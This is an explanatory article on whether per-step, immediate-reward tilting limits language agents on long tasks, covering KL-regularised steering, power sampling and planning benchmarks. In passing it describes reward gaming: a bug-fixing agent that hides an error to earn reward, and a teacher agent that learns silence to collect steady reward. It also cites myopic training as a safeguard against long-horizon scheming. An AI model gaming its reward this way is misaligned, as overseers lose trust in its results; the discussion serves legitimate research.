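# Whether tilting each step on immediate reward limits what language agents can achieve over long tasks

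## What it means to tilt an agent's choices, and what is in dispute

A language agent is a language model that acts in steps. It writes text, a program runs any command in that text and returns the result as more text, and the model continues until the task ends. Developers can tilt the agent's choices with a score, raising the probability of choices that score well and lowering the probability of the rest, while keeping the agent close to the ordinary model. Researchers disagree about what this can achieve over a long task if the score counts only each choice's immediate reward. Some hold that such an agent cannot pursue a distant goal coherently, while others hold that individually mild choices can still add up to strong pursuit of a goal. The answer matters to developers who want agents to finish long tasks, and it matters for safety because some researchers favour short-sighted training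 to keep agents from learning long schemes.

### A bug fix as an episode

An agent asked to repair a program that crashes on 29 February might search the code for date handling, open a file, change a line, run the tests, read the error message, change another line and declare the job finished. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained agents for this kind of work in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*. Each action was one call to a tool, such as a file editor or a command line, and an agent could take up to 50 actions in the final evaluation. At the end, the agent received a reward of 1 if the code passed every unit test (a small program that checks whether the code behaves as it should) and 0 otherwise.

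The full run from bug report to final check is an episode, and its total reward is the return. In bug fixing, the return is the last reward, since every earlier one is zero. Other tasks give rewards at several steps, and the return is their sum. Many treatments, including the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), shrink later rewards by a discount factor, but a plain sum is enough for a task with a definite end.

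A step is the unit at which choices are scored. It can be one token (a word or part of one), one step of written reasoning, or a whole turn. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), a turn consists of a passage of reasoning (a chain of thought), an action, and the environment's response. Step size matters because scoring a whole turn can select between plans, rather than between words as scoring a single token does.

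A policy assigns a probability to every possible next action, given the history so far. The unsteered model is the reference policy, π_ref. It already encodes a lot of knowledge about repairing software, and steering only changes the probabilities of actions it might have taken anyway.

### Tilting and the parameter β

Tilting multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the score and then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

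π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here y is an option, r(y) is its score, and Z is the rescaling constant. A larger β makes the tilt milder. When β is very large, the exponential is close to 1 for every option, so the agent behaves like the reference policy. As β shrinks towards zero, the agent almost always takes the highest-scoring option.

Suppose the reference policy would edit the file at once with probability 0.6, write a script that reproduces the crash with probability 0.3, and run the whole test suite with probability 0.1. Suppose writing the script scores 1 and the other two actions score 0. With β = 1, the probability of writing the script rises from 0.30 to 0.54. With β = 0.25, it rises to 0.96. The other two actions become less likely but keep their six-to-one ratio.

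The usual measure of how far a tilt has moved the agent is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the tilted policy's choices, in nats if the logarithm is natural. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain it as the amount of evidence that an observer, unsure whether the tilted or the reference policy is acting, should expect to gather for the right answer by watching the tilted agent. The KL divergence is about 0.12 nats for the milder tilt in the example and about 1 nat for the stronger one.

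The exponential form has a justification. Among all policies, the tilted one achieves the highest value of expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from π_ref. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), which uses β for what many papers write as 1/β, proves this with an identity that holds for any policy μ:

E_μ[r] − β · KL(μ‖π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(μ‖π)

The first term on the right does not depend on μ. The second is never negative and is zero only when μ equals π, so π is the unique best choice.

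Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpreted this result in Bayesian terms. The reference model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. They point out that without the KL term, the best policy would produce only the highest-scoring text. Their interpretation also separates the target distribution from the method of reaching it. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty changes the model's weights to approximate the target, while guided sampling keeps the weights fixed and changes how text is sampled. Any limit on what the target distribution can do therefore applies to both methods. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, start from the same equivalence and study sampling from the tilted distribution as a separate problem.

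Much then depends on what the formula tilts. Whole-episode tilting takes y to be a complete episode and r(y) to be its return, and rescales once. Per-step tilting applies the formula afresh at every step:

π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(u(s, a)/β)

with s the history so far, a the next action and u(s, a) a score for that action. The two procedures generally produce different agents even when the step scores add up to the return, because the rescaling constant at each step depends on the history.

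Huang and colleagues collected training data with a method closely related to per-step tilting. At each turn, their agent proposed several candidate actions, a second language model graded them, and the agent carried out only the one with the highest grade. The second model graded the actions before the agent ran any of them, so it had to judge each one by how promising it looked.

### Three things called myopic

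The word "myopic" has at least three meanings in this debate, and an agent can be short-sighted in any one of these senses but far-sighted in the other two.

A scoring signal is myopic when it counts only the reward of the current step. For example, a developer could score the bug-fixing agent each turn on whether its latest command ran without an error. The developer could use this score even with a model that was previously trained to maximise the return of whole episodes and writes out a plan before it acts. A signal that scores one turn at a time isn't necessarily myopic. One criterion in Huang and colleagues' grading scheme favours actions that are likely to turn up useful evidence, which credits a turn for what it makes possible later.

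A training objective is myopic when it has a short horizon. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train agents to maximise only the reward of the next action, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning also counts the expected value of everything that follows. But their reward can reflect long-term effects, because it includes approval, an overseer's forecast of how useful an action will be, made before its consequences are known. They also note that a myopically trained agent can behave sensibly over long stretches even without approval, much as models trained to predict the next token can write coherent paragraphs.

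The third meaning concerns the model's own reasoning. The online essay *How LLMs are and are not myopic* uses "cognitive myopia" for a model that does not consider the future at all, and argues that training on next-token prediction does not produce such a model. For example, a model predicts the next move in a chess game better if it works out the likely replies several moves ahead. A second essay, *Non-myopia stories*, lists other ways short-sighted training might produce a far-sighted model, including imitation of far-sighted people.

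Conversely, a model that never thinks ahead can act as if it did. The optimal value of an action is the expected return from taking it and then acting as well as possible. As McGill University's *Lecture 10* (2026) sets out, a policy is optimal exactly when it chooses only actions with the highest optimal value. An agent with a lookup table of these values could therefore handle a long task perfectly without reasoning about the future when choosing, because the computation that produced the values would already have accounted for it.

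### Two measures of optimization power

Optimization power is how far steering moves outcomes towards a goal. Two natural measures of it are the return gained over the reference policy and the KL divergence from that policy. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that for an ideal tilt the gain in expected reward equals β times the sum of the KL divergences in the two directions, from π to π_ref and from π_ref to π. In the bug-fixing example with β = 1, each direction comes to about 0.12 nats, and the expected score rises by 0.24, from 0.30 to 0.54.

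Real steering is seldom ideal, so the KL divergence sets only an upper limit on the gain in reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that when rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, a divergence of K nats allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). Two nats allow at most two standard deviations, and doubling that limit takes eight nats. The gain can also be zero, because if steering changes only how the agent phrases its comments in the code, the KL divergence grows but the tests pass no more often.

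In experiments on single responses, Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared several methods on two tasks, making answers safer and summarisation. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, came close to the theoretical maximum reward for the KL it used. Three common training algorithms (PPO, GRPO and DPO) gained substantially less reward at the same KL.

A flawed score can make KL divergence an even less reliable guide to true reward. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained models against an imperfect reward model and treated a second reward model as the true standard. According to Aouad and colleagues, true reward first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then declined as optimization continued. A large KL divergence therefore shows that steering has changed the agent a lot, but the agent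 may be no nearer the goal.

### The case for a limit

The argument for a limit is that immediate reward can be absent or misleading. If all the reward comes at the end, as in bug fixing, the immediate reward of every earlier action is zero. The exponential of zero is 1, so the tilt leaves the reference policy unchanged until the final step, after most of the important choices have been made. Rewards along the way can be worse than none. An agent rewarded for making a crash disappear may wrap the faulty line in code that hides the error, then build further changes on top of a fault it can no longer see. A stronger tilt would make that mistake more likely.

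Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the strongest version of this case in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They study agents that always take the action with the best step score, which is per-step tilting in the limit as β goes to zero. They prove that for any step score that prefers one action to another, there is an environment in which such an agent earns nothing while a better policy earns an arbitrarily large reward. The agent commits to an attractive first move, its later choices build on that move, and it rarely recovers.

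They then extend the argument from the score to the model itself. They argue that chain-of-thought reasoning also selects whatever looks locally plausible at each step, so better reasoning of the same kind will not produce coherent planning. That, they say, requires explicitly simulating possible futures, using later outcomes to inform earlier choices, and replanning after each action.

### The critics' reply

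Critics can accept the theorem and still deny that it describes language agents. They name three ways distant goals can affect a step-by-step choice.

One option is to replace immediate reward in the per-step formula with a value estimate, which predicts from a partial episode the reward still to come. Rohatgi and colleagues show that with an exactly correct value function, sampling one action at a time reproduces the tilted distribution over complete responses. Choosing step by step then doesn't put the agent at a disadvantage, provided that good enough estimates can be obtained.

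The planning can also come from the reference policy. If the model already plans, in its internal activations or its written reasoning, a mild tilt only has to make one plan somewhat more likely than another when the model chooses between them. The model will then tend to continue the plan it has started, so the tilt doesn't have to build one from separate nudges.

An experiment by Cohen and colleagues shows how little KL divergence such a redirection can require. Their agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned reward when the student's replies sounded positive. With a KL budget of 20 nats for an episode of 256 tokens, the agent learned to say nothing, since an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a steady half-point. Most of the divergence came in the first few exchanges. After that, the reference model also assigned silence a high probability, so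 staying silent added almost no further divergence. The researchers trained this agent on the reward of the whole episode, so the experiment doesn't show whether training on immediate reward alone would have produced the same strategy.

Feedback from the environment is the remaining route. The bug-fixing agent does not have to foresee every consequence of an edit, because it can see some of them in the test results and adjust its next choice. Huang and colleagues observed that agents often refer to files that do not exist, or introduce temporary bugs, and then correct themselves with little harm to their chance of success. Useful changes stay in the code, and each new turn starts from them. Critics therefore think modest improvements can accumulate over an episode, whereas Wang and colleagues expect early errors to accumulate.

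## How tilting each step differs from tilting the whole episode

The difference between per-step and whole-episode tilting has an exact formula when the step scores add up to the return. A two-step example shows that this difference can determine whether steering helps or hurts.

### Rescaling once or at every step

Write an episode as a series of actions a_1, …, a_T. Let s_t be the history before action t, and r_t the reward for that action. Whole-episode tilting has a single rescaling constant, or normaliser, Z:

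P_whole(episode) = π_ref(episode) · exp((r_1 + … + r_T)/β) / Z

Per-step tilting on immediate reward divides at every step, by a normaliser that depends on the history:

Z_t(s_t) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s_t) · exp(r(s_t, a)/β)

Multiplying the step probabilities together gives the probability of the episode:

P_step(episode) = π_ref(episode) · exp((r_1 + … + r_T)/β) / (Z_1(s_1) · … · Z_T(s_T))

The numerators are identical, so the two procedures agree only if the product of the Z_t is the same for every episode the reference policy can produce. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) similarly notes that, in text generation, rescaling at every token generally gives a different distribution from rescaling once, except in special cases where the normalisers do not depend on the text generated.

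Each Z_t is the average of exp(reward/β) over the actions the reference policy might take next, so it is large when the next action is likely to earn a high reward. Dividing by it cancels the credit an episode should get for reaching a promising position. In bug fixing, where only the last step earns a reward, every Z_t equals 1 except the final one, which is large when the code is nearly right. Whole-episode tilting favours the early edits that lead to such code, but per-step tilting does not, because it divides by the final Z_t.

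The product is constant when the steps are independent. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) considers symbols drawn independently, with a reward that averages the rewards of the individual symbols. In that setting, tilting each symbol and tilting the whole block give the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence. An agent answering a list of unrelated questions comes close to this case. Step-by-step selection can even take less compute there. Keeping the best of n draws for each symbol improves every symbol, while keeping the best of n blocks gains little because the average reward of a long block varies little from one draw to the next.

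Ordinary text generation lacks this independence, and the problem was known there before anyone raised it for agents. Many systems keep only the most likely next tokens and rescale their probabilities. *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024) compares rescaling at every token with rescaling once over complete strings. It proves upper limits on the KL divergence between the two resulting distributions, and shows that for some language models the divergence cannot be small.

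The difference sometimes matters little in practice. Hamidieh and colleagues combined several models, each trained on a different reward, to predict the model that training on a new reward would produce. In their theory, probabilities are normalised once over complete responses, but their method normalises at each token. When the new reward was a mixture of the old ones, the method still recovered most of the reward gained by actual training, and correcting for the normalisers barely changed the reward. But this case is more favourable than tilting on immediate reward, because training on complete responses had already adjusted each model's token probabilities for what tended to follow.

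### The exact rule for the next step

An agent can carry out whole-episode tilting one step at a time if it uses the right score. To find the correct probability of an action, add up the tilted probabilities of all the episodes that start with the history so far and then take that action. Those episodes share the rewards already received, which cancel, leaving

P_whole(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · V(s, a) / V(s)

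V(s, a) is the expected value of exp(remaining return/β) if the agent takes action a in state s and the reference policy then finishes the episode. V(s) is the average of V(s, a) over the reference policy's actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one.

The return still to come consists of the immediate reward and everything after it. If s′ is the history after action a, then

V(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/β) · V(s′)

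The exponential is the ordinary tilt on immediate reward. Per-step tilting leaves out the factor V(s′), which contains information about the future. Both rules give the same probabilities when V(s′) is the same for every available action, as it is at the last step, where V(s′) equals 1.

This rule explains Rohatgi and colleagues' result about exact value functions. Any limit comes from leaving V out of the step score, and developers can estimate V only imperfectly for real tasks.

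Replacing immediate reward with another score for unfinished work doesn't necessarily give V. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) studies methods that train a reward model on partial responses and use its scores to choose each token. The resulting token probabilities are proportional to a ratio between two tilted policies, one for text of the current length and one for text a token shorter. Because each length has its own tilted policy, the tokens don't come from a single policy tilted on the complete response.

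### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B gives no reward and leads to a second choice between two options, with rewards of 4 and 0. The reference policy picks each option with probability one half at both choices. Its return is 1 half the time, 4 a quarter of the time and 0 a quarter of the time, so its expected return is 1.5.

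With β = 1, tilting on immediate reward multiplies the probability of A by e, or about 2.72, and the probability of B by 1. After rescaling, the agent picks A with probability 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. If it does pick B, it then takes the option worth 4 with probability 0.98. Its expected return is

0.73 · 1 + 0.27 · 0.98 · 4 = 1.79

Whole-episode tilting gives weights to the three complete episodes:

- A: 0.5 · e¹ = 1.36
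- B, then 4: 0.25 · e⁴ = 13.65
- B, then 0: 0.25 · e⁰ = 0.25

The weights sum to 15.26, so the agent picks B with probability 13.90/15.26 = 0.91. Its expected return is 3.67.

The next-step rule gives the same answer without listing complete episodes. V is 2.72 for A and (e⁴ + 1)/2 = 27.8 for B, so the probability of choosing B is 27.8/(27.8 + 2.72) = 0.91. Per-step tilting divides the weights of the two B episodes by 27.8, the normaliser at the second choice, and leaves the A episode's weight unchanged. This division accounts for the whole difference between the agents.

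A stronger push widens the gap:

| β | Immediate reward: probability of A | Immediate reward: expected return | Whole episode: probability of A | Whole episode: expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (no steering) | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.95 | 0.28 | 2.81 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.79 | 0.09 | 3.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.36 | 0.005 | 3.98 |
| Approaching 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

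A mild tilt on immediate reward helps because it makes the agent better at the second choice while still letting it reach that choice fairly often. The expected return peaks at about 1.95 near β = 2. As β falls further, the agent takes the quick reward more often, and the return drops below the unsteered model's 1.5 at about β = 0.62 and approaches 1. Wang and colleagues' theorem describes the extreme version of this failure, in which the agent earns nothing.

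Comparing the agents at the same β is slightly unfair, because whole-episode tilting moves further from the reference policy. At β = 1, its KL divergence from that policy is 0.94 nats, against 0.27 for tilting on immediate reward. But whole-episode tilting at β = 2.22 also has a divergence of 0.27 nats, and its return is 2.68, compared with 1.79 for tilting on immediate reward. The extra return comes mainly from using the divergence to shift the first choice toward the better option.

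The example gives the agent control over both choices. If a coin flip decided between 4 and 0 after action B, the agent could not tilt the coin. The next-step rule would still pick B with probability 0.91, because V averages exponentials and so heavily weights lucky outcomes. The expected return would be only 1.91. The policy that best balances expected reward against KL divergence would pick B with probability 0.73 at β = 1, because B's average payoff is 2. In an uncertain environment, the correct score therefore averages ordinary reward over chance events and uses the exponential formula only for the agent's own choices.

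### Low temperature and the power distribution

Researchers have studied the difference most closely when the score is the model's own log-probability. Each step is one token, the episode is one complete response, and there is no environment. The log-probabilities of the tokens add up to the log-probability of the response, so the step scores add up exactly to the return.

Tilting on this score raises the reference probability to a power:

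π_ref · exp(log π_ref/β) = π_ref^α, with α = 1 + 1/β

Raising a model's next-token probabilities to the power α and renormalising them at every step gives low-temperature sampling, which favours the likeliest tokens, with a temperature of 1/α. Doing the same once over the probabilities of complete responses gives the power distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) shows that the power distribution is the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β when the reward is the response's log-probability. Most of its experiments use α = 4, which corresponds to β = 1/3 and a temperature of 0.25.

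*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) drew attention to this distinction. Karan and Du wanted to know whether reinforcement learning teaches models new ways of reasoning or mainly increases the probability of responses that were already likely. If the latter, sampling from the power distribution should give similar gains without any training. Their first proposition is that low-temperature sampling does not sample from the power distribution, and they call the belief that it does a common misconception.

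The proof compares the weights that the two methods give to a candidate token. The power distribution raises the probability of each complete continuation to the power α and then adds the results, while low-temperature sampling adds the probabilities first and then raises the total to the power α. In the paper's example, one first token leads to a single response with probability 0.40, and another leads to two responses with probability 0.25 each. With α = 2, the first token's weight is 0.40² = 0.160 under both methods. The second token's weight is lower under the power distribution, at 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125, but higher under low-temperature sampling, at (0.25 + 0.25)² = 0.250.

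Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in a different paper also called *Reasoning with Sampling*, prove that low-temperature sampling and the power distribution can disagree almost completely over just two tokens. In their construction, the less likely first token has one certain continuation, and the more likely one has many equally likely continuations. Suppose the more likely token is three times as likely as the other and has ten continuations. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling picks the less likely token about 1% of the time, and the power distribution picks it 92% of the time.

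Tomihari and Sato give an exact measure of the gap for any two candidate tokens a and b. It uses Rényi entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H_α(p) = log(Σ p^α) / (1 − α)

A certain outcome has an entropy of zero, and N equally likely outcomes have an entropy of log N. Let q_a and q_b be the reference model's distributions over everything that could follow each token. The odds of a against b under the power distribution, divided by the same odds under low temperature, equal

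exp((1 − α) · (H_α(q_a) − H_α(q_b)))

If the continuations are equally spread out, the ratio is 1 and the two methods agree about those tokens. In the example with ten continuations, the entropies are 0 and log 10, so the ratio is 10³ = 1,000. That factor raises the odds in favour of the certain token from 1:81 to 1,000:81.

The general formula for V also takes a simple form here. In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) prove that the exact next-token probability is the low-temperature probability multiplied by a factor for the future, then rescaled. This factor is the expected value of (probability of the continuation)^(α−1) when the reference model finishes the response. At the last token there is no continuation, so the two methods give the same probabilities.

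### How much the difference is worth on benchmarks

Nobody can compute the power distribution's normaliser for real text, because it sums over every possible response. Karan and Du therefore used a Metropolis–Hastings sampler. It picks a random position in a draft, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on how likely the two versions are. With enough repetitions, the drafts follow the power distribution. They made ten such attempts for each block of 192 tokens and generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

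They tested three models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters on MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems), HumanEval (164 programming problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). On MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% with ordinary sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with the power sampler. After training on mathematics problems with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the same model scored 78.5%. On HumanEval, which that training did not cover, the power sampler scored 57.3% and the trained model scored 53.7%.

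The comparison with low temperature is more informative about per-step tilting than the comparison with reinforcement learning, which received much of the attention. Low temperature alone produced 19 points of the 25-point improvement on MATH500. Tilting each token on its own log-probability, with no information about later tokens, therefore achieved most of the gain.

Zhou and colleagues later retested low-temperature sampling and Karan and Du's sampler with their own test code, averaging eight runs. The table gives the sampler's percentage-point advantage over low temperature in each set of tests.

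| Benchmark | Model | Original tests (2025) | Rerun (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| MATH500 | Phi-3.5-mini | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B | 9.8 | 2.5 |
| HumanEval | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| HumanEval | Phi-3.5-mini | 14.7 | 2.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5 | −0.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3.6 | −0.7 |
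| GPQA Diamond | Phi-3.5-mini | 7.1 | −0.7 |

The advantage in mathematics remained. The advantage in programming shrank, mostly because low temperature did better in the new tests, and the advantage in science questions disappeared. The science benchmark, GPQA Diamond, is small enough that a single run has a standard error of about three points, so most of the original differences there could have been noise. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (Meng, Xie and Chen, 2026) also reports results for power sampling, but its baseline figures for the two Qwen models are identical to Karan and Du's, so they add no independent support. For a third model, DeepSeek-Math-7B, it reports GPQA Diamond scores of 43.0% with low temperature and 34.5% with Karan and Du's sampler.

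Other groups looked for ways to supply the missing information with less computation. Ji and colleagues estimate the future factor directly by having the model write several short continuations of each candidate token. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, turn the normaliser argument into an algorithm. They generate many responses in parallel at low temperature and weight each one by the product of its Z_t. From time to time they drop responses with small weights and copy those with large ones. The logarithm of the weight is (1 − α) times the sum of the Rényi entropies of the next-token distributions along the response, so a response loses weight wherever probability was spread over many possible next tokens. They also prove that low temperature gives the least variable weights of any method that proposes the next token without considering later ones. On MATH500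 with Qwen2.5-7B, their method scored 71.5% and took 1.6 times as long as ordinary sampling. Karan and Du's sampler scored 70.6% and took 28 times as long.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that none of these samplers comes close to the power distribution with a realistic amount of computation. All three samplers are exact only in the limit of infinite computation. With less, they argue, each ends up keeping the most likely candidates and discarding the rest.

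The diagnosed problem differs by method. In Karan and Du's sampler, as α grows, acceptance depends almost entirely on whether the new draft is likelier, so the sampler behaves like a hill climb and gets stuck. In Ji and colleagues' method, the values being averaged differ so much that one lucky continuation determines the estimate. In Azizi and colleagues' method, a few candidates soon hold nearly all the weight. In a run with 64 parallel responses, the effective number of responses fell to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final responses had only six distinct beginnings among them.

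Talwar and colleagues then tried a cruder procedure that does not try to match the power distribution. It generates 16 responses at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. On MATH500 with the Qwen2.5-7B base model, low-temperature sampling scored 63.1%, Power-SMC 70.6% and the crude procedure 70.0%. Generating 16 complete answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability per token scored 67.2%. Zhou and colleagues found a larger advantage for careful sampling. They modified Karan and Du's method so that it rewrites drafts from points where the model suddenly became uncertain, and compared it with choosing the most likely of many ordinary answers, using about the same number of tokens. Their sampler won all six comparisons when those answers were drawn at normal temperature, and five of six when they were drawn at low temperature.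 These results show that the sampler is better at finding likely answers, but not that its samples follow the power distribution.

If the critique is right that the samplers missed their target, the earlier benchmark scores do not measure what exact whole-episode tilting would achieve. They are still evidence that looking beyond the next token helps with mathematics. The crude procedure also uses information that low-temperature sampling lacks, because it compares 64-token stretches or complete answers.

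To test the target itself, Talwar and colleagues trained models to match the power distribution directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 75.4% at low temperature to 78.4% on MATH500, and from 35.1% to 41.0% on GPQA Diamond. Phi-3.5-mini gained two points on MATH500 and lost a fraction of a point on GPQA Diamond. The Qwen2.5-7B base model collapsed into very short answers. Every extra token lowers the probability of a response, so the power distribution favours short responses. The imperfect samplers had avoided this problem because they did not match the distribution exactly.

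Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found another weakness in the target. When the final answer was chosen by majority vote over several samples, power sampling lowered the score in seven of nine combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points, even though it could raise the total probability of correct responses. This can happen when many moderately likely lines of reasoning lead to the correct answer and one very likely line leads to a wrong one, because raising each line's probability to a power favours the wrong answer. They also show that for values of α close to 1, the KL divergence of the tilt is about (α − 1)²/2 times the variance of the log-probabilities, which differs greatly between problems. The same α, and so the same β, can therefore be a mild tilt on one problem and a drastic one on another.

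These failures come from the score. Whole-episode tilting correctly favors responses with a higher total score, but the score here is log-probability, which is only a rough proxy for correctness. Tomihari and Sato show that the gain in true reward depends on how closely true reward and log-probability vary together under the power distribution.

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn the missing information and then do without the search, by training models on weighted responses from a sampler like Power-SMC. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% on a set of MATH500 problems when it generated one answer per problem, and 79.2% when the sampler used 16 candidates. After training, it recovered 94% of that gain with a single answer. In a model already trained with reinforcement learning, lowering the temperature gave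 no improvement, but this training added 4.4 points. The sampler may have missed the exact power distribution, as Talwar and colleagues argue, but the model still learned something useful about complete responses from it. The model's weights now held information that the sampler had needed many candidates to find, so it could choose tokens one at a time without search.

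## Where tilting on immediate reward fails and where it is enough

In mathematics, low-temperature sampling achieved most of power sampling's improvement, which suggests that a likely next token often leads to a likely answer. Wang and colleagues study tasks in which the step score favors the wrong action. Their agent has an exact model of where each action leads and a score for every available action, and it takes the highest-scoring one. Any failure must therefore come from how the agent chooses, not from uncertainty about its surroundings.

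### How the proofs work

Two actions are enough to prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. Suppose the score ranks action a above action b. Choose an environment where neither action gives an immediate reward, a leads to a dead end, and b leads to a state whose only action gives a reward of M. The agent takes a and gets nothing, while the best policy gets M, which can be as large as we like. The proof doesn't depend on where the score comes from, so it applies both to immediate reward and to a language model's rating of how promising each action looks, as long as the score stays fixed when we choose the environment.

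Beam search, which keeps several partial episodes and extends the highest-scoring ones, has the same problem. Suppose the beam holds B partial episodes. An environment can have B + 1 dead-end actions that score 1 and one good action that scores 0. The dead ends fill the beam, and the search drops the good action before reaching the reward it leads to. A beam large enough to hold every partial episode would avoid this, but the number of partial episodes grows exponentially with the length of the task.

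Lookahead does escape this particular trap. An agent that simulates one move beyond each candidate action, and adds up the rewards, sees 0 after a and M after b. It succeeds because the reward is only one move further on. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that adds up the next k rewards can still fall short of the best policy by at least

R_max · ⌊(H − 1)/(k + 1)⌋

where H is the number of actions in the episode, R_max is the largest single reward, and the brackets mean rounding down. The environment in this proof repeats the same fork and always puts the reward one move beyond the agent's view. In an episode of 50 actions, an agent that counts three rewards ahead can miss 12 of them. The theorems therefore separate agents by how far they see compared with how long rewards take to arrive. They don't show that lookahead of a fixed depth is safe on long tasks.

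### The experiments on knowledge graphs

Wang and colleagues tested whether real models fall into such traps by using questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which links join entities such as people and places. The agent starts at an entity named in the question and follows one link per step until it reaches an answer. Questions in the WebQSP benchmark mostly need one or two links, and those in the CWQ benchmark typically need two to four. For each question, the researchers supplied a piece of the graph that contained a path to the answer.

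The experiments compared three ways of using the same step score, with Llama 3.1 8B as the default model. The single-step agent took the top-scoring link. Beam search kept the eight best partial paths. The lookahead agent added each candidate link's score to the score of the link the agent would follow after it.

They also built a more elaborate method, FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), based on Monte Carlo tree search, a technique from game-playing programs. Before each move, FLARE runs 16 simulations up to three moves deep. A language model grades the simulated paths by comparing them with one another, and each possible first move gets the average grade of the paths that begin with it. FLARE makes the move with the highest average, then plans again from the new position.

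The table shows how often each method took a trap at its first move, and how often it answered correctly when Llama 3.1 8B ran inside Think-on-Graph, an existing agent program.

| Method | Trap at first move, CWQ | Trap at first move, WebQSP | Correct answers, CWQ | Correct answers, WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 56.3% | 51.8% | 46.9% | 73.8% |
| Beam search | 72.4% | 69.9% | 51.3% | 77.1% |
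| Lookahead | 24.7% | 18.9% | 52.7% | 77.9% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 14.6% | 58.1% | 85.6% |

The single-step agent also recovered from mistakes less often. After its first error on CWQ, it still reached the answer 5.2% of the time, compared with 21.4% for lookahead and 29.6% for FLARE. On the same benchmark, Llama with FLARE did as well as GPT-4o, a much larger model, which scored 58.2% when choosing one step at a time.

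A first move counted as a trap if it ranked near the top on the step score but cut off the answer or made the route to it much longer. This definition makes any method that maximises the step score tend to pick traps. Beam search took a trap about 70% of the time on WebQSP but still answered 77% of the questions, so either only some questions contained traps or many agents recovered from them. Lookahead took traps about a third as often as beam search but answered barely more questions correctly, so traps evidently explain only part of the difference in accuracy.

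Wang and colleagues then forced the agent's first move. All the methods performed equally well after a correct start, and all failed after a move into a trap, though the paper gives no figures for this result. They conclude that early commitment is the main cause of failure. But the result also means that greedy choice was good enough for the rest of the path after a correct first move. Most questions need at most four links, so few decisions remained after the first, and the experiment is weak evidence about episodes of 50 actions.

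FLARE's lead over plain lookahead could come from looking further ahead or from using a different signal, a model's grade for a whole path. Comparing single-step choice with lookahead is cleaner because both use the same score. Looking one link further raised accuracy by 5.8 points on CWQ and 4.1 on WebQSP. The average gains across four models and two agent programs were 6.7 points on CWQ and 6.5 on WebQSP.

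A test on household tasks weakens the claim that agents must simulate the future when they choose. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulated home, some plausible actions lead to irreversible dead ends. On 200 tasks, an agent that alternated reasoning with action succeeded 61.3% of the time, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. A policy trained with reinforcement learning, which reasoned before acting but did no tree search, reached 77.4%, a difference of less than one task. Wang and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as planning done in advance and stored in the model's weights, and on these tasks it worked about as well as planning during the task.

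FLARE also depends on a simulator that gives the true result of each move, which many agents don't have. In *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents*, Holt, Ruiz Luyten and colleagues have the model predict the results itself, using facts it extracted from earlier episodes.

### What changes when the choice is random

An agent that always picks the highest-scoring action never takes b, but a tilted agent with β above zero sometimes does, and we can give a lower bound on how often.

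Let Δ be the largest difference in reward between two actions available in the same state. The normaliser Z_t, being an average, cannot exceed exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest reward on offer at that step. The tilt therefore multiplies the probability of any action by at least

exp(r_t/β) / Z_t ≥ exp((r_t − r_max)/β) ≥ exp(−Δ/β)

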